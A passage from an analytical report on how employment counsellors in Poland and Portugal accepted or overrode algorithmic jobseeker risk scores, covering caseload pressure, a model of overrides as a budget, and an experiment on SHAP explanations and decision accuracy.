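The software made it easier to accept a result than to change it. The warning and the required justification are the clearest examples of a technological factor, although the 2022 study discusses surveillance as a matter of policy, and the ministry had chosen to have changes recorded. The list of standard justifications could have helped test why counsellors so rarely changed results. If typing was the main obstacle, changes should have become much more common once counsellors could pick a reason from a list. If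 they mainly feared having to answer for their changes, the list would have made little difference. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues believe changes probably became more frequent, which would fit the first explanation, but counsellors may also have made more changes as they gained experience.

### Did counsellors simply agree?

All these explanations assume that counsellors disagreed with the software more often than they changed its results. The ministry, however, concluded from the small number of corrections that the tool made few errors. It argued in its reports that the tool was doing its job because the profiles had not met with "mass opposition" from employment office staff. It proposed relying on staff's intuition and treating each correction as a sign that the tool had measured someone wrongly.

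Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues object that the ministry treated counsellors' agreement with the scores as evidence in place of a proper validity test, which would check whether the scores measured what the designers said they measured. The evidence was also weak because one of the same reports acknowledged that staff avoided making corrections. And the ministry had helped to produce this agreement by telling counsellors that the tool was more objective than they were.

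The ministry also considered reprogramming the algorithm to predict when a counsellor would change a profile and make the change automatically. The reports contain no sign that it went ahead, but the corrections were one of its reasons for moving the limits between profiles. Using the data this way was risky because half of the counsellors and a third of the offices had made no corrections, so the adjustments reflected the views of staff who had been willing to record an objection.

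The best direct evidence on agreement comes from a 2019 survey of 190 offices, carried out in the year Poland abolished profiling after a Constitutional Tribunal ruling. Asked what they did when the automatic result seemed wrong, 18 per cent of staff said they always corrected it, 40 per cent mostly corrected it, 9 per cent corrected it about half the time, 24 per cent mostly left it alone, and 9 per cent never corrected it. So 82 per cent left at least some profiles unchanged when they believed them to be wrong, including a third who left most or all of them unchanged.

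These answers rule out the idea that acceptance always meant agreement. They do not show that disagreement was common, though, and they can even support the ministry's view. Let $d$ be the share of profiles that counsellors thought wrong and $c$ the share of those that they corrected. The override rate is then

$$r = d \times c$$

If "mostly" means three quarters of cases and "mostly not" means one quarter, the respondents corrected nearly 60 per cent of the results they thought were wrong. An override rate of 0.58 per cent would then mean that they thought only about 1 per cent of profiles were wrong.

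That is probably too low, because the two figures come from different times. By 2019 counsellors had five years' experience and a list of ready-made justifications, and the override rate may have been several times higher than at the start. If counsellors in 2014 corrected only a tenth of the results they thought wrong, they disagreed with nearly 6 per cent of all results. The survey also relied on memory, and it counted one employee per office equally, whether that person had profiled fifty people or a thousand. Some respondents may have overstated how often they changed a profile they thought wrong, because it is awkward to admit leaving it in place. The question also missed counsellors who had already chosen answers to get the profile they wanted, since they would have had no reason to think the result wrong.

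The ministry's 2016 survey shows widespread dissatisfaction, but mostly with things other than how the software grouped people. Of the offices surveyed, 80 per cent wanted changes to the rules on profiling, and 88 per cent thought the law assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. An office could hold both views and still believe that the software put people in the right groups. A counsellor might agree that a man with poor health and no qualifications was far from the labour market, but think it absurd that this barred him from nearly every programme.

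Counsellors probably accepted most of the proposed profiles because they agreed with them, or at least had no reason to object. About two thirds of the unemployed were in profile II, which offered the widest range of help, so a counsellor who wanted to help them had no need to change it. Agreement is least plausible as an explanation for profile III. If 30 per cent of the proposals in 2014 were for profile III, counsellors overturned at most about 1 in 50 of them, and that assumes every recorded change moved someone out of that profile. Yet more than half of the offices later complained that the restrictions attached to the profiles sometimes prevented them from helping people.

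## What caseload and time pressure did to discretion

To overrule a profile, a counsellor has to learn something about the jobseeker that the score missed, and then spend time acting on it. A heavy caseload makes both harder. In a five-minute conversation she may never hear that a man has lost his home, so she has no reason to question his profile. If she does hear it, she still has to justify any change in writing, which gives her a reason to leave the profile alone when other people are waiting, even if she doubts it.

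Poland has good figures on caseloads and interview times. The evidence that they affected overrides is much thinner.

### Twenty seconds a question

In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each client counsellor. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the reform gave these staff the task of profiling without improving the offices' already poor staffing. Part of the load came from the rule that tied free public health insurance to registration. Employment offices had long complained that this rule brought in people who could not or did not want to work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the labour ministry tried to change it, but the finance ministry did not agree.

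According to the ministry's records from all the offices, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or just under 20 seconds for each of the sixteen required questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took at most four minutes, or 15 seconds a question. In that time the counsellor had to ask the question, explain it if necessary, listen to the reply and find the closest entry on the list. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly.

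These figures don't show that interviews became shorter between 2014 and 2015, because one is an average and the other a share. If the short interviews in 2015 averaged three minutes and the rest about ten, the overall average would still have been 5.2 minutes. A short interview also didn't always mean that the counsellor knew little about the person. In 2014 offices were profiling everyone already on their registers, so some counsellors must have known the person from earlier meetings.

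When the counsellor had never met the jobseeker, though, five minutes left little time for anything outside the questionnaire. Shared offices made this worse. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suggest that the lack of privacy could make it hard for both people to concentrate and lead to errors of judgement. It probably also discouraged jobseekers from mentioning a criminal record or an addiction, the kinds of facts a counsellor would need in order to disagree with the score.

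Counsellors with a caseload of 234 could have held interviews longer than five minutes, though it would have been a burden. Half an hour with each person would have taken 117 hours, or about 15 eight-hour working days, spread over the first half-year of profiling. Counsellors also had to draw up action plans, refer people to vacancies and deal with new registrations, and offices evidently put those tasks first. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became a routine procedure over time. The interviews were therefore probably short both because counsellors had so much work and because offices saw little value in them.

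### What a written reason cost

Shortly after profiling began, researchers working with Panoptykon found that one understaffed office was handling 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. If one counsellor carried out 65 of these interviews, they would take 455 minutes, leaving 25 minutes of an eight-hour day for everything else.

Nobody measured how long it took to write a justification, so the table below assumes five minutes. Overriding one case in ten would mean writing 6.5 justifications a day on average. These would add 32.5 minutes and take the total past eight hours.

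| Share of profiles changed | Time spent on justifications per day | Interviews and justifications together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58% (national rate in the first half-year) | 2 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| 4% | 13 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| 10% | 33 minutes | 8.1 hours |
| 25% | 81 minutes | 8.9 hours |

The example assumes that one counsellor saw all 65 people, but the published account doesn't make clear whether the 60 to 70 were per counsellor or for the whole office. If two counsellors shared them, each would have had less than four hours of interviews and about 16 minutes of writing justifications at the 10 per cent rate. The writing would then have been a nuisance but would not have made the day's work impossible.

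The five-minute assumption also matters. If choosing a reason from the ministry's standard list took half a minute, changing one profile in ten would have added only about three minutes to the day. Once the list existed, typing time can hardly have been the main reason for leaving a wrong profile in place.

The extra appointments that followed for people in profile II took more time than the five-minute justification. If Ewa's counsellor moves her from profile III to profile II and then sees her once a week instead of twice a year, that is 50 extra appointments a year. At seven minutes each, they take nearly six hours. Even fortnightly meetings would add almost three hours.

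Overrides that gave people more help added to the counsellor's appointments. Moving someone from profile II to profile III, which reduced their help, required the same justification but saved the counsellor hours of appointments. Time pressure therefore discouraged the first kind of override and may even have encouraged the second. The national override rate combines the two, so it can't show whether this happened.

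### Selection after profiling

Even if the counsellor makes the change, Ewa may still not get on a course, because the override only lets her be considered and staff must still choose who gets the place. According to Flaszyńska, referrals to job vacancies made up 44 per cent of the help that offices gave to people in profile II over the whole period of profiling. Referrals to internships made up 10 per cent, and vocational training only 0.5 per cent.

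The bonuses for getting programme participants into work influenced that choice. The manager who spoke of "picking raisins" openly told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that staff should choose people who were certain to attend the training or internship, and compared helping weaker candidates to making someone with one leg shorter run a race. With the right choices, the manager said, the office would have some 6,000 satisfied clients and the minister would see high efficiency rates. "We get bonuses, so we are happy too," the manager added.

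This incentive is a problem because the people most likely to find work after a course are often those who would have found it anyway. In an invented example, an office has 20 places and two kinds of applicant. Stronger applicants have an 80 per cent chance of finding work with the course and 75 per cent without it. Weaker applicants have a 40 per cent chance with the course and 15 per cent without it.

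| Who gets the 20 places | Participants who find work | How many would have found it anyway | Jobs gained through the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Weaker applicants | 8 | 3 | 5 |

An office that chose the stronger applicants would report twice the success rate while achieving a fifth as much. The manager seems to have believed, roughly, that weaker applicants gained little from courses or did not turn up, which would make this approach reasonable. But the indicator counted people who found work, so it could not show whether that was true.

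Bonuses explain less about how counsellors divided their time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that extra attention to people in profile II did not automatically improve an office's results. They see this focus more as a way of economising when time and programme places were short. The counsellor who called profile III "a big plus" believed it suited jobseekers too, because people who were ill or did not want a job had little use for more appointments. That was probably true of some people in the group, but a counsellor who saw them for a few minutes twice a year would have had trouble noticing when it was not.

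Similar pressures continued after Poland abolished its three profiles in 2019. The OECD's *Developing Public Employment Services for Economically Inactive People in Poland*, which drew on interviews with staff from eight local offices, found that projects were still judged mainly by the number of people placed in jobs, with little attention to how long the jobs lasted or how good they were. Abolishing the profiles removed a formal barrier to help, but offices still had a reason to prefer the candidates who were easiest to place.

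### Overrides as a limited budget

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats a caseworker's overrides as a limited supply rather than as separate choices in each case. Downstream places, managers' tolerance and working time are all limited, so an override used today may not be available tomorrow.

In one mathematical model, a caseworker faces a fixed number of rounds and can override the standing rule in only some of them. In each round, two households arrive and one place is available. The rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can see how much each household would benefit, and may give the place to the other one if it would benefit more. The gain from an override, $\Delta$, is the difference between the two benefits. It is zero when the rule has already chosen the household that would benefit more.

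Let $V(\tau, k)$ be the highest total welfare the caseworker can expect with $\tau$ rounds and $k$ overrides left. With $\tau$ rounds remaining, including the present one, she should override when there is a gain and

$$\Delta \geq V(\tau-1, k) - V(\tau-1, k-1)$$

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose she has two rounds left and one override. In each round there is a one in two chance of no gain, a one in four chance of a gain of 2 and a one in four chance of a gain of 10. If she saves the override for the last round, she can expect a gain of

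$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 10 = 3$$

She should therefore use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. In the second case she knows the rule's choice could be improved and has the power to change it, but she leaves it in place without deferring to the rule.

If every gain in the example were a hundred times larger, the value of waiting would rise from 3 to 300, but the caseworker's decisions would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues' main result extends this to a broad class of cases. They write each household's benefit as $I = a + sX$, where $a$ shifts all the benefits by the same amount, $s$ sets how spread out they are and $X$ has a distribution of fixed shape. They prove that, for any number of rounds and overrides left, the chance of an override depends on that shape and not on $a$ or $s$.

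When a caseworker should use her overrides depends on how common very large gains are compared with ordinary ones. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should wait for those cases, but if most gains are of similar size, she should use her overrides earlier and more routinely. In one set of simulations with two rounds and one override, making very large gains more common reduced the chance of an override in the first round from about 32 to 20 per cent.

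Pokharel and colleagues used data from 2008 to 2014 on homelessness services in the US city of St. Louis, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing without a scoring tool. The researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 household characteristics and counted departures from it as overrides. When more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the rule would have placed it in transitional housing. An increase of 4.4 exits, a typical variation, went with 19 per cent lower odds of such an override. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

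Both patterns fit the model, but they have other explanations. Caseworkers would respond to free places even if they never thought of overrides as a budget, and households that had waited over the weekend may have been in a worse state by Monday. Pokharel and colleagues treat the data as a consistency check. They could not observe the gains, so they could not use the data to test the main result.

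The model needs some care when applied to Poland. The Polish rules set no maximum number of overrides, so any budget for them would have come from working hours, scarce programme places or managers who disliked too many changes. The model also assumes that the caseworker immediately sees the gain from an override, which a Polish counsellor with 20 seconds per question often could not. Finally, it assumes that she wants to do the most good, but the Polish bonuses rewarded job placements.

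One Polish finding fits the budget idea badly. In the model, an unused override is worth nothing after the last round, so a caseworker who still has one in that round will use it for any gain. Someone who is saving overrides should therefore use some of them eventually, yet about half of Polish counsellors made no changes during the first half-year. The comparison isn't exact, because these counsellors had no final round to plan for. Still, their lack of changes is easier to explain if every override was burdensome, or if their office discouraged all overrides, than if they were saving them for later.

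### Did lighter caseloads lead to more overrides?

The most direct test would be to compare offices with different caseloads. If workload kept counsellors from overruling the software, counsellors with fewer jobseekers should have changed more profiles. No such comparison appears to have been published for Poland, and no Polish study varied caseloads experimentally.

The data for a comparison probably existed. The ministry knew how many staff each office had and could tell which offices had made no changes. Caseloads also vary between offices. *Zatrudnienie w wojewódzkich i powiatowych urzędach pracy* ("Employment in regional and local labour offices"), the 2024 staffing report by the Polish labour ministry (MRPiPS), gives a national average of 124 unemployed people per client counsellor, with a range from 45 in Ruda Śląska to 407 in Przemyśl. Profiling had ended five years earlier, so these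 figures can't explain any override, but if caseloads varied nearly as much in 2014, a strong effect of caseload should have been easy to find.

Even then, the result could have been misleading, because offices with light caseloads may be in places with plenty of jobs, where the software proposed profile III less often and counsellors had less to object to. A fairer test would have given randomly chosen counsellors in the same office more time per interview, then compared how often they and their colleagues changed the proposed profile.

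Changes over time don't show whether caseloads affected overrides either. The OECD reports that the number of clients per labour office employee, counting all staff and not only client counsellors, fell from 95 in 2014 to 48 in 2022. Caseloads therefore probably fell during at least part of the profiling period. Researchers believe that overrides became more common, but counsellors' growing experience could also explain that.

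The remaining studies rely largely on what staff said about their work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count working conditions among the reasons overrides were rare. ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), the announcement of a seminar at a technology assessment institute in Vienna, describes Sztandar-Sztanderska's evidence as showing that frontline staff relied too much on algorithmic advice. Interviews can show that counsellors felt rushed and what they did about it, but they can't establish how many more profiles they would have changed with twice the time. If caseload was the main obstacle, the third of offices that made no changes should have been among the busiest, but nobody seems to have reported whether they were.

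## Portugal's experiment with changing risk classes and showing reasons

The Portuguese risk class, unlike a Polish profile, predicted whether someone would still be out of work after a year. Researchers could therefore record the counsellor's decision and later check whether the counsellor or the prediction had been right.

The first published study, *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), examined how counsellors used the tool, not how accurate they were. It combined qualitative and quantitative evidence on counsellors who had a risk score to help them choose support, and organised that evidence around two ideas, detachment from a decision and attachment to it. Roughly, a counsellor who leaves the risk class to the system is detached from the decision, while one who still sees the decision as hers to make and answer for is attached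 to it.

These ideas help distinguish counsellors who agree with a class from those who merely defer to it, which cannot be done from override statistics. A counsellor can also be so attached to her own judgement that she still assesses people exactly as she did before the tool was introduced. Zejnilović and colleagues found that the hoped-for benefits of such tools, such as more equal treatment, were complicated to achieve in a working public agency. Daum's (2019) teaching case on the same employment service also describes managerial difficulties in introducing data-driven profiling.

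The later papers on the experiment don't name the country, but other evidence identifies it as Portugal. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* names the Portuguese service as the one whose counsellors received SHAP explanations, and the paper's lead author had worked on the earlier studies. The screens shown in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* are in Portuguese. One of the model's features is PALOP, the usual abbreviation for the African countries where Portuguese is an official language.

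### What counsellors saw

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. When someone registered, the counsellor ran a model that used 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. The screen showed a risk score (the estimated probability of long-term unemployment) and a risk class of low, medium or high. At three centres, 79 counsellors also saw a SHAP explanation, a list of the features that had moved the prediction most. The 77 counsellors at the other three did not.

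SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the features as the players and the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction as the payoff. For example, suppose the average predicted risk is 30 per cent and Rui, an invented jobseeker, is 58 and has a degree. The model would predict a risk of 50 per cent from his age alone, 35 per cent from his degree alone, and 60 per cent from both. Age adds 20 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted second, so SHAP gives it the mean, 22.5 points. The degree adds 5 or 10 points, so it gets 7.5. The two shares add up to the 30-point difference between Rui's predicted risk and the average. With 95 features, the calculation works the same way but covers far more combinations.

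For a high-risk prediction, counsellors saw the six features that had raised the risk most. For a low-risk prediction, they saw the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium-risk prediction, they saw three of each. The list for a high-risk jobseeker therefore left out anything in their favour, even if it had greatly lowered their risk score.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović warn in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) that counsellors may also misread the list, taking a statement about the model for a statement about the world. Rui's degree raised his score, but that doesn't mean he would find work sooner without it. When features measure nearly the same thing, as age and age group did in the Portuguese model, their contribution to the score is split between them, so adding one can push another down the list. Many listed reasons, such as being over 56, also give a counsellor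 nothing to act on when she chooses support.

After keeping or changing the model's class, the counsellor rated her confidence in the result from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the jobseekers' actual outcomes in December 2021, when everyone who had registered during the experiment had had at least eighteen months to find work. Counsellors got no feedback on the accuracy of their decisions, so they could not learn from their mistakes during the trial.

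### Which classes they changed

The two papers that analyse the changes in detail identify the kinds of jobseeker whose class counsellors tended to raise or lower, but neither gives an overall override rate. Wan and colleagues used LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors, to find the factors most useful for predicting whether a counsellor would raise, keep or lower the class.

| Features that went with raising the class | Features that went with lowering it |
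|---|---|
| Citizenship of a non-EU country | College education |
| Origin in a Portuguese-speaking African country (PALOP) | Previously a student |
| Nine years of schooling | Looking for a first job |
| No personal employment plan | A personal employment plan |
| No social integration subsidy | Social integration subsidy |
| No earlier long-term unemployment | Earlier long-term unemployment |
| | Desired job in one professional category, labelled scientific research in the 2024 paper |

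Most of the table fits what a counsellor might reasonably believe. A recent graduate who wants a research job looks like a good prospect, and a foreign citizen with nine years of schooling may face obstacles missing from the records.

Counsellors tended to lower the risk class of people who had been long-term unemployed before, and of people receiving the social integration subsidy, a benefit for those on very low incomes. This probably reflects the lack of a class above high risk more than a belief that past unemployment helps people find work. Receiving the subsidy was the strongest sign of a high-risk prediction from the model, so many recipients started in the top class, which counsellors could only lower. People without the subsidy more often started in lower classes, which counsellors could raise. The subsidy was still strongly associated with high risk in the final classes.

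College education is harder to explain this way. In the 2024 analysis, which used only the counsellors who saw no explanations, it had by far the strongest link with lowering the class. Yet, other things being equal, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for people with a college education. The researchers do not explain why, and counsellors had no way to find out. One guess is that graduates may wait longer for a suitable job.

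Wan and colleagues also conclude that counsellors' thinking is simpler than the model. Their LASSO regressions used 145 coefficients to describe the model's predictions, 121 to describe the counsellors' decisions as a group and 62 for an individual counsellor. The last figure is weak evidence because the six centres had roughly 290 registrations per counsellor during the experiment, and LASSO usually keeps fewer coefficients when it is fitted to fewer cases.

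### When counsellors overruled a high-risk prediction

The 2024 paper examines 5,728 high-risk predictions, about one for every eight people who registered at the six centres. The researchers treated the high class as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and the low and medium classes as predictions that the person would avoid it. A counsellor who lowered a high class therefore reversed the prediction, so either the counsellor or the model was right, but not both.

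Their regression estimates how likely the final class was to be right, comparing predictions with similar risk scores made in the same quarter. Leaving out those two controls, it has the form

$$\text{accuracy} = \delta_0 + \delta_1 E + \delta_2 C + \delta_3 A + \delta_4 EC + \delta_5 EA + \delta_6 CA + \delta_7 ECA$$

$E$ is 1 if the counsellor saw explanations. $C$ is 1 if college education was among the six listed features, or would have been if the counsellor had seen a list. $A$ is 1 if the counsellor changed the class. The gap in accuracy between kept and changed predictions is then

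$$G = -(\delta_3 + \delta_5 E + \delta_6 C + \delta_7 EC)$$

The published coefficients are −0.433 for $\delta_3$, 0.047 for $\delta_5$, 0.277 for $\delta_6$ and −0.166 for $\delta_7$. For example, where counsellors saw explanations and the list included college education, the gap is 0.433 − 0.047 − 0.277 + 0.166 = 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points.

| Did the counsellor see reasons? | Was college education one of the six features? | Kept predictions more accurate than changed ones by |
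|---|---|---|
| No | No | 43.3 points |
| No | Yes, though not displayed | 15.6 points |
| Yes | No | 38.6 points |
| Yes | Yes | 27.5 points |

In all four situations, the risk classes that counsellors changed turned out wrong much more often than those they kept. This does not necessarily mean that they should have kept every class the model assigned.

The same results give a rough idea of how often they did not. When the researchers add the counsellor's change and its interactions to the regression, the share of the variation in accuracy that it explains rises from 2.9 to 14.5 per cent. If counsellors changed a share $s$ of the predictions, and a share $q$ of the final classes was right, then approximately

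$$g^2\,s(1-s) = 0.116\,q(1-q)$$

where $g$ is the average gap. With $g$ at about 0.36 and $q$ anywhere between 50 and 70 per cent, $s$ comes out at between a quarter and a third. The equation has a second solution, with counsellors changing two thirds or more, but the standard errors in the same table suggest that they kept well over half.

This estimate covers only high-risk predictions, but it is far above the 0.58 per cent of profiles that Polish counsellors changed in their first half-year. The Portuguese screen may help explain the difference. Counsellors had to select a class and a confidence level in every case, so agreeing with the model took nearly as much effort as disagreeing, whereas in Poland only a change meant extra work. The Portuguese risk class also guided the choice of support without barring people from programmes. The Portuguese counsellors had attended an information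 session and agreed to take part, and they knew that researchers were interested in their judgement.

### Why the gap does not prove ignorance

A large gap would have appeared even if counsellors had picked the predictions to change by drawing lots. Suppose the model's high-risk predictions are right with probability $p$. The ones a counsellor keeps will also be right with probability $p$. The ones she changes will be right only when the model was wrong, with probability $1 - p$. The gap is

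$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

A gap of 43.3 points corresponds to a $p$ of about 72 per cent. If the model was right about 72 of every 100 people in the high-risk class, random changes would be right about 28 of every 100, a difference close to the one the researchers found. The other three gaps correspond to 58, 69 and 64 per cent.

Counsellors presumably did not draw lots. Some of them may have had private information, such as a job offer that a jobseeker was expecting, and Ernst and colleagues think that counsellors in Flanders did. To allow for this, let $a$ be the share of kept predictions that were right, and $b$ the share of changed predictions that *would* have been right if the counsellor had kept them. The gap is then

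$$G = a - (1 - b) = a + b - 1$$

A counsellor who knows something useful will change predictions that are more likely to be wrong, so $b$ will be lower than $a$. But the regression results determine only $a + b$. For the gap of 43.3 points, all of the following are possible.

| Kept predictions that were right | Changed predictions the model had right | Changed predictions the counsellor had right | Effect of the changes on accuracy |
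|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | 28% | Large loss; counsellors chose no better than chance |
| 80% | 63% | 37% | Loss, though counsellors chose better than chance |
| 90% | 53% | 47% | Small loss |
| 95% | 48% | 52% | Small gain |

As the second row shows, a counsellor can have real knowledge about who will find work and still make the results worse by using it too freely. Suppose the model is right about 75 per cent of a group, and she can pick out people for whom it is right only 63 per cent of the time. She should still leave their predictions alone, because reversing them would be wrong more often than right. Changes improve accuracy only when the model is wrong about more than half of the people whose predictions are changed.

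For the gap of 43.3 points, that would require more than 93 per cent of the kept predictions to have been right, which is very high for a forecast of whether someone will be out of work a year later. So counsellors who saw no explanations probably reduced accuracy when they overruled high-risk predictions in which a degree played no large part, whatever they knew about the people.

The same counsellors did much better where college education was among the six features. The gap was 15.6 points, so their changes would have improved accuracy if the model had been right about more than 66 per cent of the people they kept in the high class, which is quite plausible. At the same risk score, their changes in these cases were right 27 points more often than their other changes. They may well have been partly right to believe that graduates find work more easily than the model predicted.

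The regression also suggests that counsellors did not choose at random which classes to change. A risk score higher by 10 points went with final classes that were 8.3 points more accurate, but this fell to 4.6 points once the researchers accounted for which classes the counsellor had changed. Most likely, counsellors mostly kept the predictions with the highest scores and changed those near the limit. This is a sensible use of discretion, but it needs no private information, since counsellors could see the score on the screen.

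The accuracy calculation also counts two mistakes equally, although they affect jobseekers differently. One is leaving someone in the high-risk class who soon finds work, which may waste a place on a course. The other is moving someone out of that class who does not soon find work, which may deprive them of priority for help they need. Overruling a high-risk prediction can cause this second mistake.

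### Reasons the counsellor did not believe

The conflict over college education let the researchers test the effect of explanations. In the control centres, a counsellor might disagree with a graduate's high score without knowing that the degree had contributed to it, whereas counsellors in the other three centres could see this on screen.

Where college education was on the list of reasons, counsellors who saw the explanations were 13.9 points less accurate than those who did not, at the same risk score. The difference was 3.5 points where college education was not listed. The extra loss of 10.4 points was statistically significant in the paper's own tests.

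Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from changed predictions. When college education was on the list, changed predictions were 19.2 points less accurate with explanations than without, and kept predictions were 7.3 points less accurate. When it was not on the list, explanations made little difference, with changed predictions an estimated 2.3 points more accurate and kept ones 2.4 points less accurate.

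Scarcer jobs around the three centres with explanations probably don't account for this result. Scarcity would have left more people there unemployed, so decisions to keep a high-risk prediction would have looked more accurate, and only decisions to change one would have looked less accurate. Both kinds of decision got worse, so counsellors with explanations seem to have become worse at telling which graduates the model had misclassified.

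In the researchers' own explanation, the list of reasons can misdirect a counsellor's attention. Rui's counsellor sees six reasons for his high risk score, including his college education, which strikes her as absurd because in her experience graduates do well. She concludes that the model has misjudged him and moves him to the medium class. She gives too little thought to his age, 58, and to his having left his last job by mutual agreement, both of which go with a higher predicted risk. Without the list, she would have had to consider Rui as a whole, and her general optimism about graduates might have led her to choose better cases to reclassify.

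This explanation is reasonable and fits the finding that changes suffered most, but the experiment recorded decisions, not what counsellors looked at or thought. The test also rests on a single feature, college education, the only one on which the counsellors' pattern of changes clearly contradicted the model. The researchers inferred the belief from the control counsellors as a group, without asking anyone. A disputed reason does not necessarily do harm. *The Duet of Representations* points out that counsellors may hold beliefs that contain useful information the model lacks. The conflict could then improve decisions, but an employment service cannot know in advance whether it will.

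Earlier reports of the same project described milder effects. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that explanations had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* describes the effect as "somewhat negative", citing the 2020 study. The 2024 finding does not necessarily contradict these reports.

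One difference is that the 2021 conference paper appeared before the researchers collected the outcomes of December 2021, so it must have used earlier or less complete evidence on who was right. The other is that an average can hide a harm confined to certain cases. If college education appeared in a fifth of the high-risk explanations, the average loss over all high-risk predictions would be about 5.6 points. If high-risk predictions also made up an eighth of all assessments, and explanations had no effect on the rest, the average loss over all jobseekers would be only 0.7 points. An analyst could fairly call that overall loss negligible, although the harm would be serious for the graduates concerned.

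### Confidence

Explanations are supposed to help counsellors judge when to trust a prediction. If they did, counsellors' confidence would rise where their decisions were more accurate and fall where they were less accurate.

Zejnilović and colleagues (2021) found that showing explanations had a small positive effect on counsellors' confidence. Wan and colleagues then asked whether this effect depended on what the explanation contained. They identified the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final classes, including age, the social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment, and counted how many appeared among the six listed reasons. They also counted how many of the listed reasons were features associated with raising or lowering the class. They conclude that counsellors became relatively more confident when the explanation matched what they already believed,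 a form of confirmation bias.

The word "relatively" matters here, as the averages behind the comparison show.

| Decisions | Listed features matching the counsellors' own | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| All | Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Class raised | None | 3.81 | 3.73 |
| Class raised | Two or more | 3.61 | 3.79 |
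| Class lowered | None | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| Class lowered | Two or more | 3.78 | 3.76 |

Over all decisions, a well-matched explanation raised counsellors' confidence by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, while one with no familiar reason lowered it by 0.25. When counsellors raised the risk class, however, familiar reasons increased their confidence by 0.18.

The first comparison is flawed because counsellors chose the final class after seeing the model's proposal. If they usually kept it, the features that predict their final classes are largely the features that drove the proposal. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison describes the algorithm and the counsellor together, but assume it comes close to the counsellor's own view. The comparisons based on raised and lowered classes are better evidence of that view, because a change shows where the counsellor differed from the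 model.

In the 2024 results for high-risk predictions where college education was on the list, counsellors who kept the high class were 0.17 points more confident with explanations than without, although their decisions were less accurate. Those who changed the class were 0.06 points less confident, which was a shift in the right direction. A supervisor who used the confidence ratings to decide which of these cases to check would have been misled about the kept ones.

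### Six centres and a pandemic

For technical reasons, the researchers could not assign explanations to individual counsellors, so they randomised whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six centres show explanations, so even if those three had produced the three worst results, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. The papers report much smaller probabilities because their calculations use thousands of individual decisions. The 2022 paper, for example, tests its results by reshuffling observations rather than centres. But counsellors in the same office share managers, habits and a local labour market, so their decisions are not independent.

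The main findings are somewhat more robust than this suggests, because they come from comparing cases within each centre, such as those with and without college education on the list, and then testing whether the difference is larger where counsellors saw explanations. An office being less accurate on all cases would not produce such a result, but a poor local job market for graduates might. Wan and colleagues add that the effect on confidence mostly grew with the number of matching features, which differences between offices would not easily explain.

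The counsellors in the two groups did not differ clearly in age, sex, education or years of service, but those in the centres with explanations saw more jobseekers each month. Their centres registered about 299 people per counsellor during the experiment, against 276 in the others. These counsellors also had more to read about each person, and the added pressure may have contributed to their worse results. That pressure does not readily explain why the harm was concentrated in cases where college education was listed.

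The pandemic reached Portugal halfway through the experiment. In both groups of centres, monthly appointments were about a fifth lower than before the trial, so the disruption does not seem to have affected one group much more than the other. Counsellors were also 0.2 points less confident about high-risk cases in the second quarter of 2020 than in late 2019.

The pandemic's effect on outcomes is a greater difficulty. Suppose a counsellor lowered the class of a hotel receptionist in January 2020 because hotels always hire before the summer. In a normal year she would have been right, but the hotels closed, the receptionist stayed unemployed, and the change was counted as a mistake. A rise in long-term unemployment makes kept high-risk predictions look more accurate and lowered ones look less accurate, which widens the gap between them. The regression allows accuracy to differ from quarter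 to quarter, but by the same amount for kept and changed predictions, so it cannot correct for this.

The pandemic may have made the counsellors' usual reasons for optimism especially unreliable. They tended to lower the risk class of former students and people looking for a first job, among others. According to the OECD, the Portuguese labour market recovered quickly, but young and temporary workers felt the effects for longer. The counsellors' judgement may therefore have been better in ordinary times than the experiment suggests.

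Counsellors in both groups also saw the risk class from the employment service's old model, because the service's internal rules required it. If the old model put a graduate at medium risk and the new one at high risk, a counsellor who chose medium may have been using her own judgement or following the old model. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. The apparent shared belief about graduates could partly reflect a difference between the two models, especially as counsellors were used to the old one.

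Finally, the counsellor's decision could affect whether the forecast came true. People in the high class were meant to get more support. If the support worked, some people whom the counsellor rightly kept in that class found jobs within the year, and the researchers' data recorded those predictions as wrong. If a counsellor moved someone to a lower class who then got less help as a result, that person was more likely to stay unemployed, and the data recorded the change as a mistake even if it had been a fair assessment at the time. The first effect narrows the accuracy gap between kept and changed predictions, and the second widens it. The regression does not include the help each person received, so it cannot show which effect was stronger.

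## How Flemish counsellors and a risk score select jobseekers for support

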